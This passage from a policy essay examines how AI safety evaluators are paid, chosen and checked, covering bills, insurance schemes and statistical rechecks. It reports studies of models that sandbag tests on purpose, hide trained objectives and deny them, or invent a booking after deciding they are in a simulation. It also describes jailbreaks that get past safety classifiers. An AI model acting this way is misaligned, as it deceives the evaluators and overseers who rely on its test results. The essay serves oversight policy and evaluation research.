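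In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The pattern has two possible explanations. The risk may have been low even though Anthropic argued for that conclusion poorly, in which case METR reported what it should have. Or METR may be stricter about details than about the overall rating, which journalists and politicians are most likely to quote. The reviews can't settle which is true, though their criticism was specific and unwelcome enough to make the first explanation more likely. They also don't show how METR would behave if it thought the risk was unacceptable, because that hasn't happened yet.

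Anthropic planned to revise its report in response to the criticism, so METR wrote an updated review. In May, it published both the update and the original, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that people read the original. Other evaluators could easily do the same.

### No direct evidence of leniency

No known study shows that AI evaluators report more leniently when a developer pays them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* says only that paid evaluators may face conflicts of interest, and the ICML paper maps where money goes without comparing what paid and unpaid evaluators found. The case for concern rests on the developer's power to control access and to decide not to invite an evaluator back, and on analogies with pollution audits, credit ratings and emissions tests.

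A good study would randomly choose which evaluators to pay, then have paid and unpaid evaluators test the same model under the same conditions. This would be hard to do on a useful scale because there are far fewer leading developers than there were plants in the Gujarat experiment. If two evaluators disagreed, the cause could also easily be skill or method rather than pay.

The analogy with Gujarat is also imperfect, because plants there had to have an audit, whereas a developer that invites METR to look for faults does so voluntarily. Such a developer may be more like the clean plants that paid extra for an honest auditor. But as governments start to require outside assessments, developers that never wanted an evaluator will have to hire one, and may look for the most lenient.

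## Laws and proposals on the independence of AI evaluators

Most existing rules on the outside assessment of AI let the developer choose and pay the assessor. Companies, researchers and campaigners have proposed that a common fund, a regulator or an insurer take over one or both of those roles. Their proposals also differ on how long an assessor may serve, who checks its work and who sees the report.

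### Rules already in force

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie note in Tech Policy Press that the code sets out when a developer needs an independent assessment. Broadly, a signatory must have qualified outsiders test a model for severe risks unless the model is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, or the developer looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

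The exception for failed searches makes sense while qualified evaluators are scarce, but developers can influence whether a search fails. A developer that offers a low fee, three days of access and a strict confidentiality agreement may get no replies. The code also lets the developer choose the evaluator and sets no limit on how long the two work together. However, developers must include outside evaluators' reports in the documents they send to the EU's AI Office, so the client is not the only one to receive the results.

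US states require less. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require them to involve any. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents regular independent evaluation as a step beyond both California's law and New York's. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, groups Illinois with these two states. It says all three require published frameworks but leave developers "grading their own homework".

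These laws may still influence later ones. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California applies SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the US and abroad.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require outside assessment of the largest AI developers nationwide. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill and that OpenAI supports it. The sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. At the end of November, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that US AI legislation had largely stalled. Bills that have not passed will lapse in January,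 when Democrats take control of both chambers, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

The bill would require two kinds of assessment. A developer of very large models would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework if it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion, it would also need an assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed private body. The IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which would give it far more discretion than an auditor checking whether the developer had followed its framework.

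The developer picks the assessor in both cases. For the annual audit, section 4(c) bars the developer from tying any payment to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Under both rules, an auditor can still hope to win next year's contract. It is unclear whether a "financial interest" means only shares or also covers a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

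The bill contains neither ban for IVOs. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations written by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must find that an applicant is independent of the AI industry before licensing it. IVOs would also have to report their funding sources. The regulations could ban result-based pay, limit an IVO's time with one client, or make staff wait before taking a job with a developer, but the bill requires none of these. Random assignment would be harder to add by regulation, because section 5 makes each developer responsible for retaining its own IVO.

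The bill is stronger on who receives the report. The IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This makes it harder for a developer to have a finding softened before officials see it, although the bill does not forbid the IVO and the developer from discussing a draft. Officials can also challenge the developer's redactions to the public version, and the Under Secretary must rule within 30 days. By contrast, Anthropic alone decided what to remove when METR assessed its research this autumn.

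The annual audit report goes first to the developer, which then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to officials. Another clause requires the developer to give the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, so the government should eventually see the full text.

Section 5(h) comes closest to a backcheck, since it lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. But the Under Secretary doesn't have to use this power, and a developer told to obtain the extra assessment could apparently hire the same IVO again. The Under Secretary could prevent that by ordering a different IVO to do the assessment, though the bill doesn't make clear who would pay.

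### What an IVO could lose

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored. This could be harsh on a careful IVO that missed a danger nobody had foreseen. The rule could also be hard to enforce against a careless IVO, because the bill counts safeguards as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and such a judgement is difficult to prove wrong.

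An IVO would risk little besides its licence. Nobody could sue it over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, which plaintiffs would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly passed a dangerous model that then caused $2 billion of damage but no injuries, it would owe nothing. The bill forbids IVOs to misrepresent their findings, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers.

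There is a reasonable case for immunity. No small organisation could pay for a catastrophe anyway, and the threat of a ruinous lawsuit might keep good evaluators out of the field. But immunity makes detection more important. Suppose an IVO has n equally valuable clients and would lose them all along with its licence. In the earlier inequality, L is then n × V, so the IVO has a financial reason to be honest only if

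d > (a − b) ÷ n

If leniency raises the chance of keeping a client by 20 percentage points, an IVO with two clients must face at least a 10% chance of detection, and one with five clients at least 4%. Paying IVOs more would not change these figures, because the gain from leniency and the value of the licence would rise together.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The power to suspend should make honest reports more useful, as the threat of closure seems to have done in Gujarat, but it also gives a developer with a dangerous model a much stronger reason to look for a lenient IVO.

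If the bill passed in its present form, states probably could not fill its gaps. Section 9 would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party auditing, so a state could not add its own rotation or lottery requirement. GAO, Congress's audit office, would at least report to Congress each year on whether IVOs were independent and how to make them more independent.

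### Verifiers that compete for clients

The IVO model grew out of legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that the government licenses. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains the reasoning before criticising it. Officials understand the most capable AI models less well than the companies building them, and detailed rules soon go out of date. The government would therefore set only the desired outcome, and private verifiers would compete to find the best ways of checking for it.

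In Fathom's version, developers would opt in. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* stresses that separate bodies would build the system, test it and set the standard. But separating these roles does not make the tester independent if the builder still hires it. This is AI Frontiers' main objection, and the leniency of New York's licensed garages supports it.

Voluntary schemes need some reward for taking part, and US proposals have offered protection in court. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from certain lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in this year's session. Connecticut passed a milder version this spring. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a multi-year pilot, and their certificates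 will help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

A full shield would make a false pass more valuable to the developer while removing one way to discover it. If a developer expects lawsuits to cost it $50 million, a certificate that blocks them all is worth up to $50 million, however bad the testing, and a verifier known to be strict would struggle to find clients. Without a lawsuit, no court could make the verifier hand over its files. Connecticut's approach seems safer because plaintiffs can still argue that the certificate was undeserved.

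Anthropic (2026) opposes such shields in its proposals for federal law, even for a developer that complies with every rule.

### A common fund, a lottery and an overseer

Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposed AI Assessment Fund, developers would not pay their assessors directly or choose them. Each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, to the fund. In July 2025, when they wrote, the largest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what a large listed company pays its auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, pick the assessors, move them to a different developer after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

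Paying assessors from a shared fund would remove their reason to please any one developer, but perhaps not their reason to please developers in general. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the fund's founding members and provide the initial money. If five companies contributed equally and could leave at any time, a company that left in protest would take a fifth of the fund's income with it. A compulsory levy would prevent this but would require a law. Contributions tied to spending have an advantage over donations because they grow with the amount of AI to assess.

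Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would require some developers of large models to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The requirement would cover developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. To prevent "evaluator shopping", a government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. Governments could also arrange pooled funding and make evaluators' staff wait before joining a developer.

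However, the only firm requirement is that the developer engage an independent evaluator, and the developer would still choose which one unless the agency decided to hold a lottery. Rating evaluators is also difficult, because their public reasoning can be rigorous even when they have left out the most damaging evidence.

Two less prominent parts of the plan could do more. First, the evaluator would publish its own review, and the developer generally could not restrict its contents, except for confidential information. Second, in some versions, the agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying more models if its evaluator had excessive conflicts of interest, inadequate qualifications or too little time. A developer that hired a lenient evaluator would then risk a penalty, whereas nearly every other scheme penalizes only the assessor.

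Brundage and colleagues concentrate on oversight of the auditors. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Developers and auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before starting their new job. The proposal also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors but doesn't choose one.

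An overseer can examine many assessors' work and spot patterns that readers of one client's assessments would miss. But it can lose money or political support, as the PCAOB's recent troubles show, and it can't enforce standards for good work until someone sets them. Brundage and colleagues partly address the lack of standards with a scale of four assurance levels, which indicates how much an auditor took the developer's word for. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. The top two would offer far more protection against a developer that deliberately deceived its auditor, but Brundage and colleagues do not consider them feasible yet.

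Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets the minimum conditions on access, pay and conflicts of interest mentioned earlier. It was drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test models. AEF-1 needs no legislation, and an evaluator can cite it when a developer proposes bad terms. But the developer can hire an evaluator that has not adopted it, so AEF-1 will work best if regulators or the developers' large customers reject reports that do not meet it.

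### Insurers in place of hired verifiers

A proposal in AI Frontiers would replace verifiers chosen by developers with a requirement that developers buy liability insurance. Insurers would have to pay for damage from dangers they missed, which would give them a strong reason to look for them carefully. They could employ evaluators themselves, who would then work for a company that loses money when a report is wrong.

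The Institute for Law and AI also argues that an insurer with several AI developers as clients might fund safety research that none of them would pay for alone. Fire protection is a similar case. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but isn't paid for doing so. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood has more reason to pay for the work, because it saves money on all of those houses.

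It is much less certain that insurers could price a rare catastrophe. Suppose an insurer puts a developer's chance of causing one at 1% a year, when the true figure is 2%. It should charge twice as much, but it still has an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, compared with 90% if its estimate were right. The insurer would discover its mistake very slowly, and in the meantime it could win business from more careful rivals by charging less.

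Limited liability weakens an insurer's incentives too, since an insurer with $5 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $5 billion or $100 billion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are, and that the private market could not absorb a catastrophe that hit many clients at once. It recommends a government database of incidents, a federal backstop for the largest losses, and licensing for independent verification organizations (IVOs), so it treats verifiers as a complement to insurers.

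Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks and could run the same exercise for AI. This shows that insurers can set a price without a history of disasters, but not that the price would be accurate. Even a rough price could be useful if it ranked developers correctly by risk, but the insurer would need to know whose safeguards were better, which evaluators already struggle to determine.

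Several variations deal with the limits on an insurer's capital. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. The government can survive a loss that would bankrupt an insurer. But if the fee depended only on computing power, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a reckless one that used the same amount.

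AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make compulsory. Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The money is certain to be available, but only up to the amount raised, and somebody must define the disaster in advance.

Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, prefers a mutual insurer, owned by the developers, that would enforce safety standards and have members review each other's incidents. Each member would have a reason to object to a reckless one, since all would help pay for its accidents, and members know more than most outsiders about how these companies work. But members could all save money by agreeing on low standards, particularly if most of the harm from a catastrophe fell on people the insurance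 would never fully compensate. Dattani has an interest in the subject, having been listed in January 2026 as working for the AI Underwriting Company.

Compulsory insurance looks most promising for moderate harms that happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. For the catastrophes that most worry AI evaluators, insurers would depend on the evaluators' judgement to set premiums, so insurance would do more to change who hires evaluators than to replace them.

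### Evaluators inside the developer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants evaluators to work inside developers with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed this in September as the first step of its plan, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for other companies. In November, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The others cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of development.

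An embedded evaluator can see a decision while the company is still making it, and can follow up a surprising result without waiting for permission to run another test. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) defends a similar plan by citing the Pentagon's inspectors inside weapons factories and federal oversight of banks and nuclear plants. The inspectors in these cases answer to the government and the company can't send them home, whereas Anthropic's embedded evaluators are there at Anthropic's invitation.

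An embedded evaluator may share an office with the developer's staff for months, so familiarity is probably a bigger risk than it was for the factory inspectors, whose visits were brief. A law could reduce this risk by having a regulator choose the evaluators, limit their stay and receive their reports directly, but without such terms embedding mainly improves access.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might favour rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford. That is a reason to examine who would control the evaluators, but it does not make closer access a bad idea.

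The same objection applies to an industry body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing in September. Rubio-Licht traces the idea to an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposing a US-led organisation to test models before release. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which US brokers pay for but can't replace with a more lenient regulator. A single compulsory tester would stop AI companies from shopping for evaluators, but its members might still keep it weak if they controlled its budget or board.

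Governments could also do the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government assessor might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. The institute was commenting on a plan for CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to examine every leading model before release. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. A government that wanted fewer obstacles for developers could therefore weaken the tests by giving CAISI too few staff.

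### The schemes compared

The table sets the main schemes side by side. A dash means that there is no known rule.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses | How long | Who checks the assessor | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer | No limit | — | Developer, then the EU's AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Developer | Developer | No limit | — | Developer, then officials and the public |
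| FRONTIER Act: IVO | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | No limit in the bill | Under Secretary, who can order a repeat | Under Secretary and developer at once |
| Connecticut's pilot | Developer | Developer, from up to five IVOs | — | State consumer-protection department | — |
| AI Assessment Fund | Common fund | The fund | Set period | Accreditation bodies | — |
| Anthropic's proposals | Developer, government or common fund | Developer, or a lottery | — | Agency that rates evaluators | The public |
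| Brundage and colleagues | Undecided | Undecided, with terms to prevent shopping | — | "Auditor of auditors" | Developer; a summary for the public |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | — | Insurer, through its own losses | Insurer |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Varies | Developer | — | — | The public, after redactions |

None of these schemes would regularly repeat a random sample of an assessor's work or pay assessors more for being accurate, as the Gujarat experiment did. An Under Secretary could use the power in section 5(h) of the FRONTIER Act for random checks. With five very large developers and two reports a year on each, IVOs would produce about ten reports a year, and repeating one in five would mean two extra assessments a year. Even if a single IVO wrote every report, collecting ten checks on its work would take five years.

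## How an AI evaluation can be checked

A developer can save a copy of an AI model, and the copy stays the same. If a regulator orders a second assessment, the second team can put the same questions to that copy a year later, thousands of times if necessary. The backcheckers in Gujarat lacked this advantage, because a plant's emissions can change a great deal in ten days.

The backchecker has to test the same copy of the model that the evaluator tested. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, note that evaluators who test a model before release typically get a development version. They also distinguish the model from the system that customers use, which adds safety filters and an interface. If an evaluator tested an early version in May and the backchecker tests the July release, a difference between their results doesn't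 show that either was wrong.

A smokestack is in some ways easier to recheck than an AI model. Inspectors agree on what a milligram of soot is, but evaluators often disagree about which of a model's answers are harmful. A model's answer to the same question can also change each time.

### Why the same test gives different results

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks, and repeated this with different settings and supporting software. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Some randomness remained even at a temperature of zero, which should remove it. Servers process requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly affects how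 the server rounds numbers, which can change one word and then everything after it.

Safety test results also vary when a test is repeated. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small models, 20 times each at various temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the requests. The problem is less severe than these figures suggest, because a request counted even if only one of its 20 verdicts differed. In the model Larsen examined most closely, verdicts varied most on requests for copyrighted text and least on requests about self-harm.

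Changes in single verdicts can also cancel out. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a rerun changed 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts on whether a model had refused, but barely changed the totals. Comparisons between models are less stable. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes two runs of the same saved models on 200 prompts (the texts given to a model). One training method seemed to raise the share of unsafe answers by 3.0 points in the first run and lower it by 5.5 points in the second. Three points on 200 prompts is only six answers, so the first result was weak even before the rerun.

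The software around a model also affects its results. A scaffold gives the model tools, such as a web browser, and carries out the actions it chooses. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one model solved 10 of 15 tasks with one scaffold and 6 with another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much rankings in 22 sets of tests reflected lasting differences, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold scored between 0.94 and 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the scores for model rankings by at most 0.10, because the tests covered too few scaffolds. An evaluator can therefore be much more confident in the ranking of a particular model and scaffold together than in the ranking of the model itself.

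Smaller changes may matter less. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes tested two models on hacking tasks. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect on success, though a higher temperature hurt one model. On about half the tasks in the easier set, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty that ten did.

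Whether a red-teamer reports finding nothing depends heavily on who the red-teamer is. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) followed 71 people who tried to make a model fail, with and without an AI assistant. Their average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the assistant. But 35 of the 71 found no failures either way, and could honestly have reported finding none in a model that others had made fail.

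Evaluators often use another model to grade the answers. In the institutes' tests of fraud and data leaks, human and AI graders disagreed on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, when agents started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, human graders counted it as a failure, but some AI graders counted it as a pass.

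In some cases there is no agreed answer to check against, so a backcheck can show that two evaluators applied different standards but not which standard was right. The institutes' staff could not always agree whether a task was malicious, or whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the names. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a lack of consensus on the scope, structure and assessment criteria of red-teaming.

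### Rerunning the test

The simplest check is to repeat the test on the same saved model, with the same prompts, settings and grader. This can expose invented results, copying errors and lucky runs.

Suppose an evaluator reports harmful answers in 20 of 500 trials, or 4%, and a backcheck finds 16 in 200, or 8%. If the true rate is the same for both, the best estimate of it is 36 in 700, or 5.1%. The standard error of the gap (roughly, its typical size when only chance is at work) is then

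√(0.051 × 0.949 × (1/500 + 1/200)) = 0.0185

The gap of 0.04 is about 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time.

That calculation treats every trial as independent. If each team wrote its own prompts and tried each one ten times, the evaluator's 500 trials cover only 50 prompts, and a few unusual prompts could account for the gap. With a correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same prompt, the usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. This lowers z to 1.1 and raises p to about 0.26, so the gap is no cause for suspicion. Using the same prompts in both tests avoids much of this problem.

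Even a p-value of 0.03 is too weak a reason to punish anyone, because an honest evaluator has about a 1.5% chance of looking this lenient through bad luck. If a regulator backchecked 40 honest reports this way, there would be a 45% chance that at least one looked this lenient. The regulator should ask for the saved answers and have both teams' graders mark them. If the graders disagree about the same text, the grading explains at least part of the gap. If they agree, a larger rerun will show whether the gap persists.

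A pattern across many reports is much stronger evidence than a gap in one. An honest evaluator's figures should be more favourable than the backcheck's about half the time, so the chance of this happening in nine or more of ten backchecks is about 1%, however small the gaps are.

This would also catch an evaluator that never invents a number but runs each test ten times and publishes the most flattering run. A backcheck of the same size has only a 1 in 11 chance of producing a more flattering result. Each gap would usually be too small to stand out, since the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues compared were only a few points apart. But over ten backchecks, this evaluator has a 77% chance of looking more lenient than the backcheck at least nine times. A penalty is then reasonable, unless the cause is an unusually strict grader on the backcheck team, which would make every evaluator look lenient.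 The regulator can test for this by seeing whether other evaluators checked by the same team look just as lenient.

A rerun repeats any mistake built into the test. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, lists software bugs among the things a pass rate can hide. If a broken tool stops a model from completing a dangerous task, the same failure will occur in the rerun, and the model will look harmless both times. The grading program in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* counted an answer as safe whenever the grader crashed. Rerunning that program would repeat the error, but reading the answers could reveal it.

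A rerun also can't reveal that the evaluator left out an awkward question, and an incomplete record can make a rerun impossible. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers rechecked their own ranking of eight models and found that four further results depended on choices they had not documented, such as how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable.

### A second team with its own methods

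A second team that writes its own software to test the same question can find errors that rerunning the first team's software would repeat. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes agreed on 12 office and customer-service tasks, such as writing a welcome email without revealing a colleague's password. Each built its own testing software and ran the same three models ten times on every task. The table shows how often a model completed the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely.

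| Tasks and model | Singapore's tests | South Korea's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six tasks, model A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six tasks, model B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six tasks, model C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six tasks, model A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six tasks, model B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's six tasks, model C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six comparisons are within five points. The exception is model B on Singapore's tasks, where the same formula gives a z of about 2.6. That is larger than in the invented example, even though neither institute had a client to please. The institutes differed mostly on whether the model completed the task, and both found that it handled the data safely in at least 98% of runs. An honest difference in methods can therefore produce a gap that looks like shading, and it may affect only some of an evaluator's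 conclusions.

Two teams can still make the same mistake. Both institutes used the same model to play the user and grade the results, so if it was too lenient, their figures would agree but be wrong. The tested models also sometimes noticed that they were in a simulation. In one case, a model couldn't open a flight-booking site, decided that it was in a demonstration and made up the reservation. A second team whose simulation is equally unconvincing may learn no more than the first about how the model behaves in real use.

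Agreement between two evaluation teams is weaker evidence that a finding is right if both want to keep the same developer's goodwill. When the teams disagree, someone has to investigate to learn which was right. A second team is therefore a good choice for the few findings that could stop a release, but an expensive way to check routine ones.

### Models with planted flaws

The AI equivalent of California's undercover cars is a model with a deliberately planted flaw. In 2025, Marks and co-authors organised a game with such a model. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes this line of work as one team training a hidden objective into a model and other teams trying to detect it. The game showed that researchers can set evaluators a problem with a known answer, but one model isn't enough to measure how reliable evaluators are in general.

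*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) extended that game with clean models. Some models deliberately did worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging, while the clean ones only had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. The testers misjudged most of the models, and in the first round they accused every clean one. The result is a reason for caution about current methods, but it can't be used to estimate their error rate because there was only one team of testers and its opponents were trying hard to fool it.

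Suppose a regulator plants five flaws. A good evaluator finds each with probability 0.8 and a poor one with probability 0.3. If the pass mark is three, the good evaluator fails about 6% of the time and the poor one about 84%. Five flaws are therefore enough to decide who needs a closer look, though about one poor evaluator in six would still pass. With ten flaws and a pass mark of six, the good evaluator fails about 3% of the time and the poor one about 95%.

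These figures assume that all the flaws are equally hard to find, but in practice the difficulty varies widely. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. An AI auditor, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool. Using chat alone, it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. This auditor would almost never fail the regulator's test if all five flaws were as easy to find as the concern for animal welfare, but it would fail about 88% of the time if they were all as hard to find as the tendency to defer.

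The best tool also did much better on models that had learned the planted behaviour from written descriptions than on models that had learned it from examples. A regulator should therefore test all evaluators on flaws that are similarly hard to find, and shouldn't assume that an evaluator who finds planted flaws will find natural ones equally well.

An evaluator could find every planted flaw by calling every model flawed, so a test with planted flaws also needs clean models and a count of false alarms. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, mixed in 8 clean models, and fixed the answer key before the test began. An AI auditor that could see only the models' predictions found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But it also reported many problems that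 weren't real or were too minor to matter. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, planted or otherwise, and 60% failed the check. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the 1,089 reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. The models were small, their flaws were simple, and a short program written for the purpose found all 24, so the auditor's high success rate is weak evidence about tests of large language models.

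Planting a flaw in a model tests an evaluator's honesty only if the evaluator doesn't recognise the test. The test would be hard to disguise, because there are only a few leading developers and an evaluator may work with their staff for weeks. A regulator could require a developer to secretly supply an altered copy of its model, but a developer that preferred a lenient evaluator would have a reason to warn the evaluator.

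### Paying for each flaw

Developers sometimes offer red-teamers bounties for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many questions instead of just one. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* had offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an earlier system, tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

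OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserved its full $25,000 reward for the first person to get answers to all five of the company's biology questions with a single prompt, without triggering its moderation. Such a contest encourages people to look for the worst flaws quickly, but gives them little reason to look for a second one. The developer therefore learns that at least one jailbreak exists, but not how many there are.

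An unclaimed bounty is also hard to interpret, both because people lose interest as the odds get worse and because even a long search can miss flaws. Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026 without finding a universal jailbreak. If each hour had the same small chance of success, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as about one jailbreak every 330 hours. At that rate, users who spent another 10,000 hours trying could find about 30. To make even this rough estimate, a developer must record the hours people spend on failed attempts, and a bounty doesn't pay people to report those hours.

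As with most bounties, the developer judges the claims. OpenAI sets the questions in advance, which limits its discretion over the main prize, but it can choose whether to pay for partial success. Participants also sign a non-disclosure agreement, which may stop them from publicizing a rejected claim.

The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how much the definition of a jailbreak matters. Within days of the model's launch, a researcher claimed to have broken its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique did not bypass the model's safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) describes the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed. Hall's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (2026),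 written for the security vendor 0DIN, reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on the first day, compared with 91 on the previous model. 0DIN has an interest in making such flaws seem important, but its count is compatible with the bounty result, because a jailbreak can work on some questions without being universal. The drop from 91 to 11 is also a large improvement that a bounty for the first universal jailbreak could not have measured.

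An outside judge could settle such disputes by rerunning the claimed jailbreak against criteria fixed in advance. Even three attempts can miss a real jailbreak, since one that works 10% of the time will fail all three 73% of the time. Anthropic won't pay for a report of a security flaw in its systems if the report lacks the detail needed to reproduce the flaw. A similar rule for jailbreaks would need to specify how many attempts to make and how many must succeed. Without those numbers, a developer could reject a real flaw after a few failures, and a red-teamer could claim a reward for one lucky answer.

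## Terms for an AI evaluator's contract

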